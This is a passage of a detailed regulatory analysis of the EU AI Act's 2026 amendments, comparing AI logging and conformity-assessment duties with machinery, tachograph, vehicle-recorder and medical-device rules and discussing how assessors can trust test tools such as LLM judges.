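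The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have made QMS assessment compulsory and deleted the sentence that applied points 4.3 to 4.5 of Annex VII to these products. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would reverse the problem, because a notified body could approve the organisation without testing the AI system where a product law relied on quality assurance alone, as under module H. Their article appeared on 17 July 2026, after legislators had signed the final text but a week before its publication.

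| Version of Article 43(3) | Examination and testing of the AI system | Assessment of the QMS |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI Act, 2024 | Required | Only if the product law required it |
| Commission proposal, 2025 | Only if the product law required it | Required |
| Final amendment, July 2026 | Required | Required, with periodic audits |

The European Parliament and Council kept both halves, so points 3, 4.3 to 4.5 and 5 of Annex VII now apply together. So does a paragraph of point 4.6 that requires a provider whose training data fail the requirements to retrain the system before applying again. Point 5 is the most important addition for logs because it requires the assessor to come back. Under the 2024 text, an assessor using modules B and C could have seen test results from before the sale but would have had no reason to look at post-market monitoring.

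The final text answers most of the objection, but Jacobs and colleagues also want continuous surveillance of AI systems "under operating conditions". Point 5 provides for periodic audits of the provider and lets the auditor run extra tests. The auditor may learn about operating conditions from logs, but only if the provider has them and the auditor asks for them.

### Products that can still avoid an assessor

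The amendment still allows some manufacturers to assess conformity without a third party. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has applied harmonised standards. Under Article 43(3), a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can still do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Section 2 requirements. Jacobs and colleagues list toys and certain watercraft among the products for which this option may matter. Manufacturers cannot use it until standards or specifications exist for all those requirements.

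It is unclear how the new duties work on this route. Article 43(3) states in general terms that an assessment of the QMS "shall also be undertaken" and that points 3 and 5 apply, but those points presuppose a notified body. The natural reading is that the manufacturer assesses its own QMS and the periodic audits no longer apply. If so, nobody outside the manufacturer would see the logs of an AI safety component in a toy unless an authority asked for them.

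The amendment does settle a related dispute over what counts as high-risk. Read literally, Article 6 seemed to exclude products whose manufacturers could avoid a notified body by following standards, since the law did not strictly require third-party assessment of those products. Jacobs and colleagues argued against that reading because it would have left part of Article 43(3) without a purpose. The final text supports their view, since it treats such products as containing high-risk AI and leaves the choice of procedure open.

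They also identified a gap that remains for custom-made medical devices. Medical-device law exempts most of these devices from third-party assessment, even those in the higher risk classes. AI in an exempt device is therefore not high-risk under the product route, so the AI Act's logging requirement does not apply to it by that route.

The Commission may also narrow the rules for particular products. A new paragraph in Article 2 requires it to specify, by 2 August 2027, where a product law already provides equivalent protection, so that the matching AI Act duties can be limited. These may include the duties to record, keep and hand over logs under Articles 12, 19 and 21. The Commission may not reduce the overall level of protection. Until it acts, manufacturers cannot be certain which logging duties will apply to their products.

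### Who is allowed to assess

A notified body needs a designation under the AI Act, and a new Annex XIV uses codes to define what each designation covers. To assess the station system, a body would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for machine learning on images and video. For the stroke software, it would need the image code and the one for medical devices. CV-screening tools have no code because no notified body assesses them.

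To avoid a standstill, Article 43(3) temporarily lets notified bodies already approved under a product law assess the AI in products covered by that law. The authority that approved them must have checked that they meet certain requirements on independence and competence, including knowledge of AI. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. BSI (2026), itself a notified body, argued during the negotiations that reusing existing designations should not override the AI Act's requirements, and pointed to the duty to test in point 4.4. The concern is reasonable because an organisation may know medical devices well without being able to test a neural network or judge whether a log analysis is sound.

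A recital to the amendment describes the temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules for these products apply from 2 August 2028. On that reading, a body still waiting for its designation could not assess AI during those six months, when manufacturers most need assessments. But Article 43(3) itself sets a deadline only for the application, so a body that applies in time can argue that it keeps the power until the authority decides.

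Member states have designated very few bodies under the AI Act so far, and possibly none. To designate one, a member state first needs a notifying authority to handle applications. A tracker by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, showed that by 17 June 2026 only nine member states had named both their notifying and market surveillance authorities. Twelve had done so in part and six not at all. Team-NB expected in May that designation procedures might begin in early 2027, once the necessary implementing acts were in place. The amendment should speed up these procedures by letting some bodies file a single application under both the AI Act and a product law, where the product law provides for it.

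In March, *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* (Biometric Update, 2026) reported that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited the testing company DEKRA to assess biometric AI. DEKRA described this as a first under the Act. Accreditation does not make DEKRA a notified body, because the member state still has to designate it.

The shortage is most urgent for biometric systems. The temporary power covers only AI in regulated products, so existing notified bodies cannot use it to assess the face-recognition system. Unless the standards arrive first, the system's provider will have to follow Annex VII from 2 December 2027 and can sell to a private operator only if a notified body has been designated in time to review the evidence.

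## How do other EU product laws treat machine-made records?

EU laws on machinery, vehicles and medical devices already use machine-made records in enforcement, so they give some indication of how an authority might treat an AI system's log. Machinery law comes closest to treating a runtime log as conformity evidence. Vehicle law has the strictest rules for the recorder, which an authority must approve before anyone relies on its data. Medical-device law depends mostly on patient data, and software logs are only one possible source of it.

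### Machinery: logs kept to demonstrate conformity

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. The European Commission gives 20 January 2027 as the date from which it applies. Annex III, which sets out the essential requirements for machines, contains three duties to record:

- Under section 1.1.9, a machine must collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software and of any change to that software or its configuration. The same applies to hardware that gives access to software critical for compliance.
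- Under section 1.2.1(f), the control system must have a "tracing log" of data about interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale. The log must be enabled for five years after each upload.
- A separate point in section 1.2.1 covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. If software performs a safety function in such a machine, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year after collection.

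Under the Machinery Regulation, the tracing log and the decision data both serve "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine with Annex III when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The regulation treats a record made during use as proof that a product meets the essential requirements. The AI Act has no equally direct wording, and its Article 12 requires logs for spotting risks and monitoring performance.

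Suppose a factory robot slows down when its software detects a person nearby. In March 2029 a maintenance firm uploads a new version of that software, and in June the robot strikes a worker. The tracing log would show which version was running and when it was uploaded. The decision data might show that the software detected the worker but ordered the slowdown too late, which would be strong evidence of a fault. If the data show that it detected nobody, investigators would need camera footage or a witness to establish where the worker was standing.

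The precedent is limited because both duties cover only what happens after the machine has reached the market or entered service, so these records cannot contribute to the assessment before sale. The manufacturer uses them later to defend its declaration of conformity if an authority asks. The records are also relevant to only a few of the requirements in Annex III. For example, a tracing log does not show whether the machine is too noisy or its guards are strong enough.

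The drafting also leaves gaps. The decision data must be "retained" for a year, but the tracing log need only be "enabled" for five, which could mean either that the logging function must stay on or that the entries must be kept. The five years run from an upload, so the starting date is unclear for an intervention without one, such as a technician changing a speed limit in the settings. Neither point specifies who holds the data, and the machine usually belongs to a customer, who may sell it or wipe its memory.

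"Exclusively" is the hardest word to interpret. On a strict reading, nobody may use the records for any other purpose, even a manufacturer investigating why its robot hit somebody. On a looser reading, the word limits only what the law requires, so a manufacturer may still record and use the same data for its own reasons. The strict reading fits the grammar better, but the looser one seems more sensible, because a safety law should not stop manufacturers from using the records to learn from accidents.

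### Who checks the machine's recorder

Under the Machinery Regulation, logging is one of the machine's essential requirements, so whoever assesses the machine also assesses the logging, and the recorder needs no separate approval. The manufacturer assesses most machines. Safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning need a notified body, which examines the type (module B, followed by C), verifies the single unit (G) or approves the full quality system (H).

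A European standard will fill in some of the detail. *Safety of machinery* (prEN 50742, 2025), a draft from the European electrical standards body CENELEC, has separate clauses on which interventions to record, how to log them, how long to store the evidence and how to protect it. It covers a machine's interfaces to external systems but not the systems themselves. If a machine sends its log to the manufacturer's cloud service, the standard would therefore apply to the connection but not to the cloud storage. It also does not address the user's role, although the user often controls the machine's memory.

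The standard had reached its final vote by October 2026, according to *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, an article by IBF Solutions, a company that sells software for CE marking. The article says digital evidence must be readable, and the documentation must explain how to access and interpret it. Manufacturers may use a binary format if they document it well enough for a third party to write a converter. This is useful because an authority could then read the file without the manufacturer's own software. Where digital recording is not reasonably possible, physical evidence such as a broken seal is acceptable.

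Official guidance is also incomplete. KAN's *Combating vulnerabilities with standards*, from the German commission that represents occupational safety in standard-setting, describes the Commission's planned guide as the interpretation of the Machinery Regulation, though the guide will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on 5 November 2026 the Commission's machinery experts endorsed a first set of chapters, including one on interventions and the tracing log. The editorial group had not yet agreed on the text about AI-supported safety functions, so the duty closest to the AI Act has the least guidance. The Regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so manufacturers cannot be sure whether the term covers a model that learned from data before sale and has not changed since.

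### AI in machinery after July 2026

The July 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Act's articles on logging, retention and conformity assessment do not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must amend Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

Those acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for the system itself, including Article 12 on logging. They must also reflect Articles 17 (quality management), 19 (keeping logs), 72 (post-market monitoring) and 73 (serious incidents). The list omits Article 21, which lets an authority demand a provider's logs, but the Machinery Regulation's own recording duties already presuppose such a request.

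The two sets of rules will be hard to apply together. Article 72 requires a provider to analyse data on how its system performs in use. Under the strict reading of "exclusively", a manufacturer could not use its decision data for that analysis and would have to keep a second record of much the same events. The Commission could solve this by stating that decision data may also be used for post-market monitoring. It will also have to reconcile the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs with the one year that the Machinery Regulation already requires for keeping decision data.

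Under the machinery rules, a robot with a self-evolving safety function must record its safety-related decisions from January 2027, more than ten months before the AI Act requires a CV-screening tool to log anything. Authorities may therefore get their first experience of requesting such data with machinery, although requests will probably be rare and will mostly follow accidents.

The amendment lets manufacturers rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation. If the Commission cites the draft European standard on AI logging in time, that standard could shape the logs of both industrial robots and hiring software.

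### The tachograph

Under Regulation (EU) No 165/2014, lorries and coaches in the EU carry a tachograph, which records speed, distance and whether the driver is driving, working or resting. Newer models also record the vehicle's position at certain points, including border crossings. The device exists to enforce limits on driving time, so its data are evidence about the driver and the haulage company, not about whether the lorry conforms to vehicle law.

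Much of the Regulation aims to ensure that the device can be trusted. Before a manufacturer can sell a new model, it needs type approval from a member state, which requires three certificates. One confirms that the model performs its functions, another that it resists attack, and the third that it works with other manufacturers' cards and equipment. A single laboratory under the Commission's responsibility issues the third certificate.

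A workshop approved by a member state then installs and calibrates the device. A sensor on the gearbox sends pulses as the vehicle moves, and the workshop measures how many it sends per kilometre for that vehicle with those tyres. If the setting is wrong, every distance and speed in the record will be wrong. The technical rules allow a distance error of 1% before installation, 2% at installation and inspection, and 4% in use. The workshop seals the installation, and an approved workshop must inspect it at least every two years. Member states must prevent conflicts of interest between workshops and haulage companies.

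Some drivers still cheat, for example by placing a magnet near the sensor so that a moving lorry appears to be parked. Newer tachographs compare the sensor's signal with an independent one, such as satellite positioning, and record any conflict. The device also digitally signs the data at download, so an inspector can detect later changes to the file.

Access to tachograph data depends on a person's role: drivers, companies, workshops and inspectors have different cards, and an inspector's card gives access to the most data. Companies must keep the data for at least a year. Inspectors can also query a newer tachograph by radio as the lorry passes, but the Regulation forbids automatic fines on that basis. An inspector who sees a suspicious signal has to stop the vehicle and check it. Personal data from the device may be used only to enforce the tachograph rules and certain related transport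 laws. This restriction resembles the one imposed by the word "exclusively" in the Machinery Regulation.

### Recorders in cars

Since July 2024, Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 has required all newly registered cars in the EU to have an event data recorder, which stores what the car did just before, during and after a crash. UN Regulation No 160 sets the technical requirements. The recorder keeps about five seconds of data from before the crash, including speed, braking and seat belt use. A sudden change in speed of more than 8 km/h or the firing of an airbag triggers it. A collision with a pedestrian may slow a car by much less, so some serious accidents can leave no record unless another trigger applies.

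The driver cannot switch off the crash recorder. An approval authority must approve it as part of the car's design, after a technical service has checked it against the UN rules. The data must be anonymous, and the recorder may not store the last digits of the vehicle's identification number. National authorities can obtain the data only for accident research and analysis, which under the EU Regulation expressly includes the type approval of systems and components. Crash records can therefore influence how an authority judges future equipment. But the records come only from crashes, so they cannot show how often a braking system prevented one.

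UN Regulation No 157 requires cars that can steer themselves in a motorway lane to have another recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving. It records when the driver or the system took control, when the system prompted the driver to take over and why, when it began an emergency manoeuvre, and when it detected a collision or a severe failure. Each entry has a date and a time accurate to the second. A note to the rules recommends room for 2,500 entries, which it equates with about six months of use. Once the storage is full, new entries replace the oldest.

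This log is good evidence of whether a person or the system was driving at a given moment. But it contains no camera images, so it usually cannot show why the system failed to detect a stationary lorry. An AI Act log could have the same weakness if a provider recorded only a system's outputs and when people overrode them.

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, goes further and uses operating data to test the original approval. The manufacturer must notify authorities of safety-critical occurrences without delay, and report within a month on certain problems that it has to remedy. Every year it must also send the approval authority evidence that the driving system still meets the performance requirements and that its record on the road is consistent with the assessment made before sale.

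This annual report is the closest thing in the vehicle rules to conformity evidence from a runtime log. The manufacturer must compare the results with those of the earlier assessment and send them to a recipient that can act on a discrepancy. Article 72 of the AI Act also requires a provider to evaluate whether its system continues to comply, but the provider has no general duty to send the result to anyone each year. An automated vehicle must still pass its tests before it can produce any of this data.

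### Medical devices

The central evidence under the Medical Device Regulation, (EU) 2017/745, is a clinical evaluation, not the output of a standard recorder. The manufacturer gathers and assesses data on whether the device is safe and performs as intended. The data can come from trials of the device, published studies of an equivalent one, or earlier experience on the market. The manufacturer must keep updating the evaluation for as long as the device is on sale.

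Field data are therefore accepted in the file, but they are seldom the basis for a first certificate. A new high-risk device or implant generally needs a clinical investigation (a trial in patients). The main exceptions are modified versions of a manufacturer's existing device and older devices that were lawfully sold under the previous rules and already have sufficient clinical data. In those cases, data from years of use can support a new certificate. A long log from an older AI system might one day be used in a similar way if the manufacturer could show that little had changed since.

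Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices must write periodic safety update reports after sale. Reports are due at least every two years for class IIa and every year for the higher classes, IIb and III, which probably include software that looks for strokes. Each report must give the sales volume, an estimate of how many people use the device or receive treatment with it, and, where the manufacturer can find out, how often they use it. These figures supply the denominator that the AI Act's minimum log for face recognition lacks. For implants and class III devices, the notified body must review the report and record its evaluation.

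Trend reporting covers problems that look minor individually. The manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents or expected side effects if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and may create an unacceptable danger. The manufacturer must define in advance, in its monitoring plan, how it will identify such an increase.

Suppose the manufacturer of the stroke software expects false alarms on 5% of scans. In 1,000 independent scans, it should see about 50, with a standard deviation of about seven:

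√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9

If a hospital finds 70 false alarms, nearly three standard deviations above the expected number, chance is an unlikely explanation. The manufacturer would then have to consider whether the extra alarms could harm patients, for instance by delaying other urgent scans.

Setting the threshold in advance makes this kind of evidence more credible, because a manufacturer that chooses its threshold after seeing the data can nearly always find one that it passes. The notified body can examine the plan before sale, when neither side knows the results, and check at a later audit whether the manufacturer followed it. However, the data still come largely from the manufacturer, and hospitals may report few of the problems they see. The review also depends on the quality of the notified body, as the breast-implant scandal showed.

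A manufacturer can also lose its certificate because of evidence from use. Notified bodies must audit manufacturers of these devices at least once a year, and a certificate lasts at most five years before a reassessment. Manufacturers must report serious incidents to the authorities under separate deadlines. For AI in medical devices, the AI Act itself requires reports only of serious incidents that breach fundamental rights, so that manufacturers do not have to report the same injury twice.

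### What AI Act logs add to medical-device law

The Medical Device Regulation has no general requirement that software automatically record events, so the logging requirement in Article 12 of the AI Act would be new for many devices. MDCG 2025-6, the EU guidance on how the two laws apply together, connects this logging with post-market monitoring.

The stroke software's log could supply several items for the yearly safety report, such as the number of scans, the share flagged and the software version in use. It could also show that a hospital had begun scanning much older patients than those in the original trial. The manufacturer would then know to check whether accuracy had fallen, but it would need diagnoses before it could update the clinical evaluation. Manufacturers can therefore use an Article 12 log to identify clinical questions, but will only sometimes be able to answer them from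 the log.

The Commission has a new power to limit AI Act duties that a product law already matches. This power will probably give medical-device manufacturers little relief from the logging requirement in Article 12, because medical-device law has no obvious equivalent. The two laws overlap more clearly on post-market monitoring, but the power does not extend to the AI Act's article on that subject.

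In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving the regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which now includes machinery. The AI Act's logging and retention duties would then no longer apply directly to these products, and any equivalent duties would have to come from medical-device law. The European Parliament and Council left both regulations in Section A when they amended the Act in July 2026. Unless they adopt the Commission's separate proposal, the Act's high-risk rules will apply directly to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028.

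### Could an authority approve an AI system's recorder?

The AI Act does not include the tachograph's main safeguard. For most systems in Annex III, the provider designs the logging function, assesses it and later presents its output as evidence. In some other cases a notified body examines the function, but only as one requirement among many. No independent workshop checks every two years that the function still works.

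The tachograph approach would be hard to copy for AI logs. Every lorry has a speed and a distance to record, so one specification and one test can cover them all. A CV-screening tool and a corrosion monitor have few events in common, and a provider may change its software every week. An approval body could still test the parts that most logs share, such as timestamp accuracy and what happens when memory fills up.

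Such approval would make a log more trustworthy but not more relevant. A perfectly calibrated tachograph shows that a driver rested for nine hours, but not whether the brakes work. Similarly, a certified log of a hiring tool does not show whether the tool's scores are fair.

| Law and record | Who checks the recorder before use | Who may read the data | What the data can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machinery:** interventions, software versions, safety-related decisions | Manufacturer, or a notified body for self-evolving safety functions | National authority, on reasoned request | Whether a machine in use still meets some essential requirements |
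| **Tachograph:** speed, distance, driver's activity | Approval authority, then an approved workshop | Driver, company, workshop and inspectors, each with different access | Whether driver and company obeyed the rules on driving time |
| **Car crash recorder:** seconds around a crash | Approval authority | National authorities, for accident research and analysis | What the car did in that crash |
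| **Automated lane keeping:** changes of control, failures, emergency manoeuvres | Approval authority | Depends on national and EU law | Whether the person or the system was driving |
| **Fully automated vehicles:** occurrences and yearly performance | Approval authority, as part of the driving system | Authorities, through the manufacturer's reports | Whether performance on the road matches the original assessment |
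| **Medical devices:** incidents, complaints, patient outcomes, use | No separate check; the notified body reviews the manufacturer's methods | Notified body and authorities, mostly through reports | Whether benefits still outweigh risks |
| **AI Act:** events chosen mainly by the provider | Provider for most Annex III systems, otherwise usually a notified body | Provider or deployer that holds the log; authority on reasoned request | How the system operated, and sometimes whether it still complies |

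## When does an assessor accept the output of a tool?

A tachograph has to pass its tests before anyone relies on its readings. Safety engineers apply similar reasoning to the software they use to build and test products. The more a safety claim depends on a tool, the more evidence they need that the tool works. They need hardly any for a text editor, but a lot for a program that alone decides whether a car's braking software has passed its tests.

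The AI Act has no general rule for when an assessor should accept a tool's output. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, but it does not require proof that the testing software worked. An assessor who wants such proof can use the reasoning in older standards.

### Tool confidence in ISO 26262

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, covers software tools. Engineers first rate the tool impact (TI) as TI2 if a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one, and as TI1 if it could not. They then rate tool error detection (TD), their confidence that they would prevent or notice the malfunction. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* defines TD1 as high confidence, TD2 as medium and TD3 as every other case. Together,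 the two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 can be used as it is. At TCL2 or TCL3, the engineers must qualify it by showing that it is suitable for the particular use. The numbering is confusing because a higher level means less confidence and more work.

Suppose a carmaker runs its emergency-braking software through 10,000 simulated road scenes, and a test tool marks each one as passed or failed. The tool has a fault that makes it record a pass when a simulation crashes. This could hide a braking error, so the impact is TI2. If the engineers look only at the overall pass rate, they are unlikely to discover the fault, so the ratings are TD3 and TCL3. If they also drive 200 of the scenes on a test track, they might notice a discrepancy, which would support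 TD2 and TCL2. If a second, independent tool marks all 10,000 scenes and the engineers investigate every disagreement, they can argue for TD1, and the first tool needs no qualification.

The same tool can therefore be at any of the three levels, depending on what else the engineers check. A supplier's certificate alone can't establish the tool's level, because the supplier doesn't know how the carmaker will use the tool.

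itemis' *Tool qualification*, a page from a German software company, lists four methods of qualification: confidence from past use, evaluation of how the supplier developed the tool, validation of the tool itself, and development under a safety standard. Past use counts only if it was comparable and somebody recorded the tool's malfunctions systematically. For the most dangerous functions the standard prefers the last two methods.

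### IEC 61508 and DO-330

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts development tools by how they can affect the running program. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that ends up in the program. A T2 tool tests or checks the program, so it can miss a defect but can't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the program. For T2 and T3 tools, the developer must assess how heavily it relies on the tool and how the tool might fail. For T3 tools, the developer also needs evidence that the tool meets its specification, or a way to control the tool's failures.

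In aviation, DO-178C determines when a tool needs qualification, and DO-330 sets out how to qualify it. A tool needs qualification only if it removes, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. Of the five tool qualification levels (TQLs), TQL-1 is the most demanding. A tool's level depends partly on how bad a failure of the flight software would be.

| What the tool does | Catastrophic | Hazardous | Major | Minor |
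|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Automates a check, and its results justify dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only automates a check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The middle row is the most useful for AI. A provider might start by having an automated test score its system alongside human reviewers, and later drop the reviewers because the scores look good. The provider then relies more on the same test. This can raise the tool's qualification level under the aviation rules. Under IEC 61508 it would still be a T2 tool, and the assessment of reliance would cover the difference.

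At TQL-5, users can qualify a tool without access to the supplier's development records by defining what they need the tool to do and testing that it does so. This is probably the only practical route for a provider that rents a language model from another company.

### Laboratories and quality systems

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, treats software as part of the measurement. A laboratory must validate the system that manages its data before using it, and must authorise, document and validate any change, including a new configuration of commercial software. It must also check calculations and data transfers, protect records against tampering and record system failures. The laboratory must validate methods it has developed itself and evaluate the uncertainty of its results, so an accuracy of 94% with no margin of error would not be enough.

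The standard makes an exception for commercial software in general use, which it considers sufficiently validated within the range it was designed for. This exception works for a spreadsheet's averaging function but is hard to apply to a general-purpose language model, because the model is designed for almost any task.

ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to validate the software they use in production, in measurement and in the quality management system (QMS) itself. They must do so before first use and, as appropriate, after changes, with effort proportionate to the risk. US device regulation has incorporated the standard by reference since 2 February 2026. The next day, the US regulator, the FDA, issued *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), non-binding guidance on how to decide how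 much effort is needed. It covers AI tools used in production or the QMS, but not software in the device itself.

Under the guidance, a software function poses a high process risk if its failure could foreseeably compromise safety. One example is software that decides, with little or no human review, whether a product is acceptable. The FDA compares two systems that order and deliver manufacturing materials. In the first, the risk is not high because a qualified person checks the materials before use and should catch a mix-up. In the second, the risk is high because the system also does the checking. The reasoning is much the same as for error detection in ISO 26262.

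The FDA guidance also recommends that manufacturers use system logs and audit trails, instead of screenshots or paper copies, to show that they have tested their software. The manufacturer should consider whether these records are accurate, authentic and intact. The file should also state the software's intended use, the risk analysis, the problems found, a conclusion, and who did the testing and when. So a log can prove that a test took place and what its result was, but a named person is still responsible for concluding that the software is fit for use.

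None of these standards binds a provider that tests its own CV-screening tool under internal control. Even where a notified body is involved, it would have to ask for this under its general power to require more evidence.

### Tools that test AI

Three kinds of tool produce much of the test evidence for AI systems. A benchmark harness feeds a system a fixed set of inputs and calculates a score. Automated red-teaming software generates attacks and tries them on the system. A model-based judge is a language model that grades another system's outputs. All three would be T2 tools, because they can miss a defect in the system but cannot create one.

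A harness is the easiest tool to check, because most of it is ordinary software. An assessor can run it on a system with known faults and see whether the score falls, or look at how it treats blank answers and crashes. Red-teaming tools are harder to check. If 5,000 attacks are all recorded as failures, the system may be robust, but the attacks may also have been weak, or the judge may have missed the ones that worked. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into a list of checks, one of which is whether the provider conducts adversarial testing. An assessor could complete that check without learning whether the attack software was effective.

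Judges can also overstate the number of successful attacks. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 2% of harmless outputs as harmful, and the software tries each forbidden request 100 times. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per request is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, even if the system never misbehaves. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found such inflation in practice and reported that safety judges often did little better than chance on the outputs of automated attacks. But the judges were older models, and people labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged, which made the test unusually hard.

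### Correcting a judge's count

If the provider knows how often a judge errs, it can correct the judge's total. Suppose the CV-screening tool writes a short explanation of each score, and a judge looks for explanations that count a career break for childcare against the applicant. The judge flags 400 of 10,000 explanations, or 4%. Its sensitivity, the share of bad explanations that it flags, is 0.80. Its specificity, the share of acceptable explanations that it does not flag, is 0.98.

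The flagged share *p* contains correct flags and false alarms. If *π* is the true rate of bad explanations, then:

p = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *π* gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.78 ≈ 2.6%

About 256 explanations are bad. The judge flagged 205 of them and missed 51. It also flagged 195 acceptable explanations, so nearly half its flags are false alarms. The correction estimates the total number of bad explanations but can't identify which flags are wrong.

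The two error rates are also estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this. If people had labelled 200 acceptable explanations and 50 bad ones to measure the judge, the 95% interval from this method would run from 0% to about 4.8%. Running the judge on another million explanations would barely narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 200 acceptable examples. With 2,000 of those, the interval would be about 1.6% to 3.6%.

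Finding 50 bad explanations is also a problem. At a rate of 2.6%, people would have to read about 1,950 randomly chosen explanations, which would already give a good direct estimate and leave little need for the judge. The provider could write bad examples instead, but those might be easier for the judge to detect. Lee and colleagues compared direct human evaluation with a calibrated judge on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers. For all seven judges they examined, spending the labelling budget on direct human evaluation gave the more precise estimate. On an easier benchmark, a calibrated judge did better.

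The formula fails when flags are rare. If this judge flagged 1.5% of outputs, less than its false-alarm rate of 2%, the corrected rate would be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction with GPT-5.4, whose specificity on the task was 0.968, and set the estimate to zero whenever the model flagged less than 3.2%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates on one dataset were negative because the specificity was estimated from only three labels.

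A judge that misses nearly every defect is especially misleading, because an assessor can mistake its lack of findings for a lack of defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in commercial use that found about a fifth of the defect patterns in AI agents handling transactions. In one batch it flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and no formula can recover that number from a count of zero.

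A judge's error rates measured on one system may also be wrong for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a judge mark two models' answers to biology questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance, was 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on the other's. Using the error rates measured on one model for both can lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model is better, as happened in one of the paper's case studies. A provider that updates its CV tool and wants to show an improvement should therefore measure the judge's error rates again on the new version's outputs.

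### How reliable are current judges?

Whether an assessor accepts a tool's output depends heavily on the task. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys and three candidate AI judges scored 341 items from answers to legal research questions. Measured against the attorneys' majority view, GPT-5.4 had 5.6% false positives and 7.0% false negatives. All three judges agreed with that majority at least as well as individual attorneys did. A provider that measured similar results on its own system would have a reasonable case for using a judge.

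*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found the opposite on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three LLM judges agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, but their scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). That average was itself an unreliable reference, because the annotators barely agreed on comprehensiveness, one of the qualities they scored. Still, a provider couldn't use agreement among several LLM judges as proof that they were right.

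The largest of these comparisons is by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, who collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. They recommend Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people 85% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. Chance doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, since 85% agreement on two evenly balanced verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. Part of the gap probably arises because the 85% figure leaves out ties. On questions with objectively correct answers, the 21 kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, so the choice of judge mattered far more there.

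Norman and colleagues also found two judges that gave almost identical verdicts when asked again but strongly favoured an answer because of where it appeared on the page. A provider can easily log a thousand repeat runs and show that they match, but this would prove only that the judge is consistent.

The result in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) may be the most worrying for high-risk systems. Judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. The faults that matter in credit scoring or recruitment look more like unsafe advice than explicit harm. Newer models than those in these studies are already on sale and may do better, but a provider that switches to one must validate it as a new tool.

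An assessor could reasonably accept a judge's count if people had labelled a sample of outputs from the same version of the system without seeing the judge's verdicts. The file would also need to state the judge's exact model and instructions, the number of labels of each kind and the resulting interval. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) presents open-source software for part of this work. No judge was reliable throughout its trials, and even small formatting changes could affect verdicts. If the provider can't supply this evidence, the percentage of outputs flagged is weak evidence, though the flagged outputs may still be useful as a list for people to examine.

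### When the assessor uses AI

Notified bodies have started to use AI on the files they receive. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Euro Convergence*, reports on a panel of medical-device specialists in Lisbon in May. TÜV SÜD, a German notified body, has an internal system, IDAS, that checks whether a file is complete, compares passages for consistency, recognises references to standards and marks changes between versions. GMED, a French notified body, built an online application portal first and is still deciding where to add AI. It is also looking for a way to review manufacturers' data without copying them to its own servers.

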